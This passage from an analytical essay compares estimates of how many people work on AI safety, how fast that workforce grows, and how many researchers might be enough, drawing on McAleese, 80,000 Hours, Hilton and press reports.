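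*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives even higher rates for two of the companies. It estimates that the number of employees grows each year by a factor of 2 at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at DeepMind. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026.

These figures include everyone at the companies, many of whom don't do research. OpenAI's planned hires were to work in sales and product development as well as engineering and research. According to the essay, it is hard to separate the people who advance capabilities from those who sell the product. It suggests only that the workforce might need to double every one to three years, which would be growth of 26% to 100% a year. The commenter's 30% to 40% is a reasonable guess within that range, but it describes recent years, while the 21% for safety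 goes back to 2010. The safety rate since 2022 could be almost as high if the overlooked organizations were half their present size in 2022.

McAleese counts 55 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind combined in 2022 and 85 in 2025, which is growth of about 16% a year. One reader suggested a figure of 40 for DeepMind, which would raise the rate to 20%. The drop at OpenAI may not be real, but if his figures are even roughly right, the full-time safety teams grew much more slowly than the companies as a whole.

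## How his figures compare with other estimates

Several people have estimated the size of the AI safety field since McAleese's first count, but most of them partly based their estimates on his. Any agreement with his figures is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

### The other estimate of 400

In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) explained why 80,000 Hours had raised its estimate from 300 FTEs to 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. He attributed the increase to a better estimate and didn't think the field had grown much. McAleese had published the same figure four months earlier. The two figures match partly because Hilton averaged three estimates, one of which was McAleese's.

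Hilton based his first estimate on AI Watch, a database of organizations and the people at them. He judged how many FTEs each organization had from the numbers of staff and researchers listed. For the second, he adapted Gavin Leech's method, which adds a share of academic computer science to the dedicated safety groups, and he made a similar allowance for the rest of academia. For the third, he took McAleese's 2022 figures and categorized the organizations slightly differently.

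| Estimate | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech's method, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese's figures, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 |

The totals and the bottom row come from applying Hilton's method, the geometric mean, to the figures he printed. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so the technical figure is (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3), or about 312, and the governance figure is (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3), or about 107. They add up to 419, which rounds to his 400, and the technical share is about three-quarters, as he says. An ordinary average would have given 458, because a high estimate raises it more than it raises the geometric mean.

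McAleese's figures had only a modest effect on the result, since the same calculation gives 460 without them. Leaving out Leech's method instead gives 339, so the result depends more on how much academic work counts as AI safety.

The AI Watch estimate is the closest thing to an independent check on the 2022 count. The two totals differ by one person, but this is partly luck, because AI Watch gave almost twice as many people in governance and about a quarter fewer in technical research, and these differences cancel out. McAleese trusted his technical count more than his non-technical one, but this comparison doesn't clearly support either count.

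Hilton also used slightly different criteria. He left out people who were still training for a role, some of whom McAleese had counted under "Other", and engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but weren't mainly designed for it. He estimated separately that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, using the ratio of staff to researchers at organizations with enough data. That estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 2,357, but adding it to the 400 would give 1,200 people in early 2023, more than McAleese counted in 2025. McAleese's 2022 count covered only researchers, while *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has no stated rule about support staff, so some of the apparent growth between his two counts could come from including support staff.

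### From 1,100 to "a few thousand"

80,000 Hours now gives a much higher number. In its article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) wrote that only "a few thousand people" were focused on the most important challenges from AI. 80,000 Hours starts from McAleese's 1,100 rather than a new count, and argues that his figure may be too low because it only includes organizations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. It gives no calculation for raising 1,100 to a few thousand.

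The explanation is only partly right. McAleese's tables include OpenAI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which aren't AI safety organizations by name. He does miss many academics, as readers told him, but 80,000 Hours also seems to be counting a broader group. Its list of the most worrying challenges includes small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to bioweapons, the welfare of AI systems themselves, and war between great powers. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives the same estimate but adds that not all of these people work specifically on AI systems that might seek power. The estimate is also a count of people rather than FTEs, so several part-time workers who make up one FTE would each be counted.

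The same profile puts McAleese's 1,100 next to a figure of 300 for 2022, the estimate that Hilton replaced. A reader would conclude that the field had grown 3.7-fold. Starting from 400 instead, it grew 2.75-fold, partly because the list of organizations is longer.

Whether the field has 1,100 people or a few thousand affects the estimated value of adding one more person about as much as the field's growth since 2022 does. If returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours assumes, one more person adds 37% as much to a field of 3,000 as to a field of 1,100. Growth from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 reduced the value of an additional person by almost exactly the same proportion.

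### Safety staff at the AI companies

If "a few thousand" means at least 2,000, then McAleese missed at least 900 people. The AI companies are an obvious place to look for them. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the underlying figures "a rough estimate". The figures given here come from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, which lists about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

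Nothing suggests Olson used McAleese's figures, so this may be the most independent of the recent estimates. It is also one of the hardest to interpret because, according to Mentat, the column doesn't define "safety" or disclose its counting method. The total could include alignment researchers, people who attack models to find weaknesses, policy staff, and trust-and-safety teams, who deal with abuse of a company's products. McAleese would exclude much of the last group.

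McAleese counts 85 technical FTEs at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, plus ten governance staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind, for a total of 105. He omits xAI, but this hardly affects the comparison because Mentat counts only two or three people on its safety team. The difference is greatest at OpenAI, where Mentat reports roughly 200 safety staff and McAleese lists 25. The rest of Mentat's count is about 170 people at Anthropic and DeepMind combined, where McAleese lists 80.

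The eightfold difference at OpenAI probably comes mostly from different definitions. It would be surprising if McAleese had missed seven in eight of the people doing the kind of research he was looking for, though his OpenAI figure does look low. The twofold difference at the other two companies is easier to explain as an undercount, since his figures for both already looked low.

Even so, company staff can't account for most of the gap. Replacing McAleese's 105 with the reported 373 would raise his total from 1,104 to about 1,370. Replacing his 90 technical staff at the large companies with Arb Research's 500 FTEs for "iterative alignment" would raise it to about 1,510. The two adjustments can't be added together because they may count many of the same people. A total of several thousand would have to include many people who work at universities, in governments, or on risks that McAleese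 didn't set out to count.

### A familiar growth rate

The annual review that contains the figure of 500 also puts the field's growth at "around 20% a year". The rate appears in *Methodology*, the page on how the 2025 review was put together, in an explanation of why a list compiled by hand may soon be impractical. The page gives no source for it.

The 2025 review's 20% rate is very close to McAleese's 21% for technical FTEs, but it shouldn't count as a second measurement because it may well come from him. McAleese co-wrote the review, which came out less than three months after his own analysis. He also co-wrote the previous edition, as Longterm Wiki's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* shows.

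The review does contain a separate measure of the field, the amount of work it lists. It had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The count grew by 50% in the first year and 167% in the second, far above any estimate of growth in headcount. The review's *Methodology* section gives two reasons: "We looked harder and the field has grown."

Their search for 2025 was more thorough. They collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and all posts on the Alignment Forum, among other sources. They filtered the resulting 3,300 or so candidate links with a language model and then checked them by hand. A more thorough search would have found more papers even if nobody had joined the field.

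The number of papers can also grow faster than the number of researchers for other reasons. A machine learning professor who writes one alignment paper adds a link to the review but isn't counted among the staff of safety organizations. As the term "AI safety" becomes more popular, researchers may use it for work they would have done anyway. The same people may also write more. In 2022 McAleese concluded that research output rises in proportion to the number of researchers. On that assumption, the jump from 300 links to 800 would mean that the field had almost tripled in a year, and no headcount shows growth that fast.

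Paper counts can still help show what an estimate based on organizations misses. If many of the new papers come from people McAleese's table doesn't cover, he is missing a growing part of the field, and the field is growing faster than he estimates. Testing this would require matching each paper's authors to his list of organizations. The review's totals aren't enough because they reflect both new activity and better searching.

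### How many people would be enough

In January 2023 a reader of Hilton's post asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 people to become 500 or 500,000. The reader pointed out that "somewhat under-resourced" and "extremely under-resourced" are very different claims. McAleese replied in October 2025 that a few thousand FTEs seemed "minimally sufficient", judging by what similar problems had needed in the past.

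He had set out the reasoning on LessWrong, where a reader had compared his 1,100 with the 690,900 FTEs in green jobs in the United Kingdom in 2023, and with 16.2 million jobs in renewable energy worldwide. Another reader objected that these aren't research jobs. McAleese thought that it was hard to choose a fair comparison at all, since the Apollo program took about 400,000 FTEs and the law of universal gravitation took one, Isaac Newton. He settled on four fairly recent projects that were technical and focused on a specific challenge:

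| Project | Researchers | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine (2020) | about 2,000 | about 3,000 FTEs in manufacturing and logistics |
| Human Genome Project (1990–2003) | about 3,000 | about 20 major centers |
| ITER fusion experiment (2006–present) | about 2,000, including engineers | about 5,000 FTEs in total |
| CERN and the Large Hadron Collider (1994–present) | about 3,000 on site | about 15,000 collaborators worldwide |

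McAleese got these figures from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough. They also mix units. The 3,000 researchers who took part in the Human Genome Project over 13 years could amount to far fewer than 3,000 FTEs in any one year.

The examples support his claim that a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major technical problem, but they are much weaker evidence that a few thousand would be enough for AI safety. Everyone could agree on what it meant to finish the genome project, whereas AI safety researchers disagree about what a solution would look like and how hard it would be to find. McAleese also chose mostly successful projects, which can't show how often a few thousand people work on a problem and fail.

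His examples are mainly about researchers, so I compare them with his 604 technical FTEs, not all 1,100. If the technical field kept growing at 21% a year, it would pass 2,000 FTEs in 2032 and 3,000 in 2034. 80,000 Hours thinks AI could plausibly match humans at most economically valuable cognitive work within a decade, so the field might not reach McAleese's minimum until around the time it was needed, or too late.

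80,000 Hours' broader estimate is that a few thousand people already work on these risks. It thinks this is far fewer than the problem warrants, and points out that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. That comparison is a little unfair, because it compares a charity's entire staff with people counted for the specific work they do. But according to a note in 80,000 Hours' profile of power-seeking AI, the Nature Conservancy says it employs over 1,000 scientists, which is still well above McAleese's count of technical AI safety researchers.

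One commenter accepted that a few thousand people might be enough, but replied to McAleese that having too few would be much worse than having too many, and growing too slowly much worse than growing too fast. The commenter also thought the field could be using its existing resources much faster. The argument seems right if the extra people are just unnecessary, since the loss is then mostly their salaries and whatever else they could have done, but it is less clear if some of their work does harm. 80,000 Hours notes that certain safety techniques, such as training models on human feedback, also make AI systems more useful and could speed up their development, leaving less time to deal with the risks. It doesn't think this applies to all technical safety work, so the case for having too many people rather than too few depends partly on what the extra people would do.
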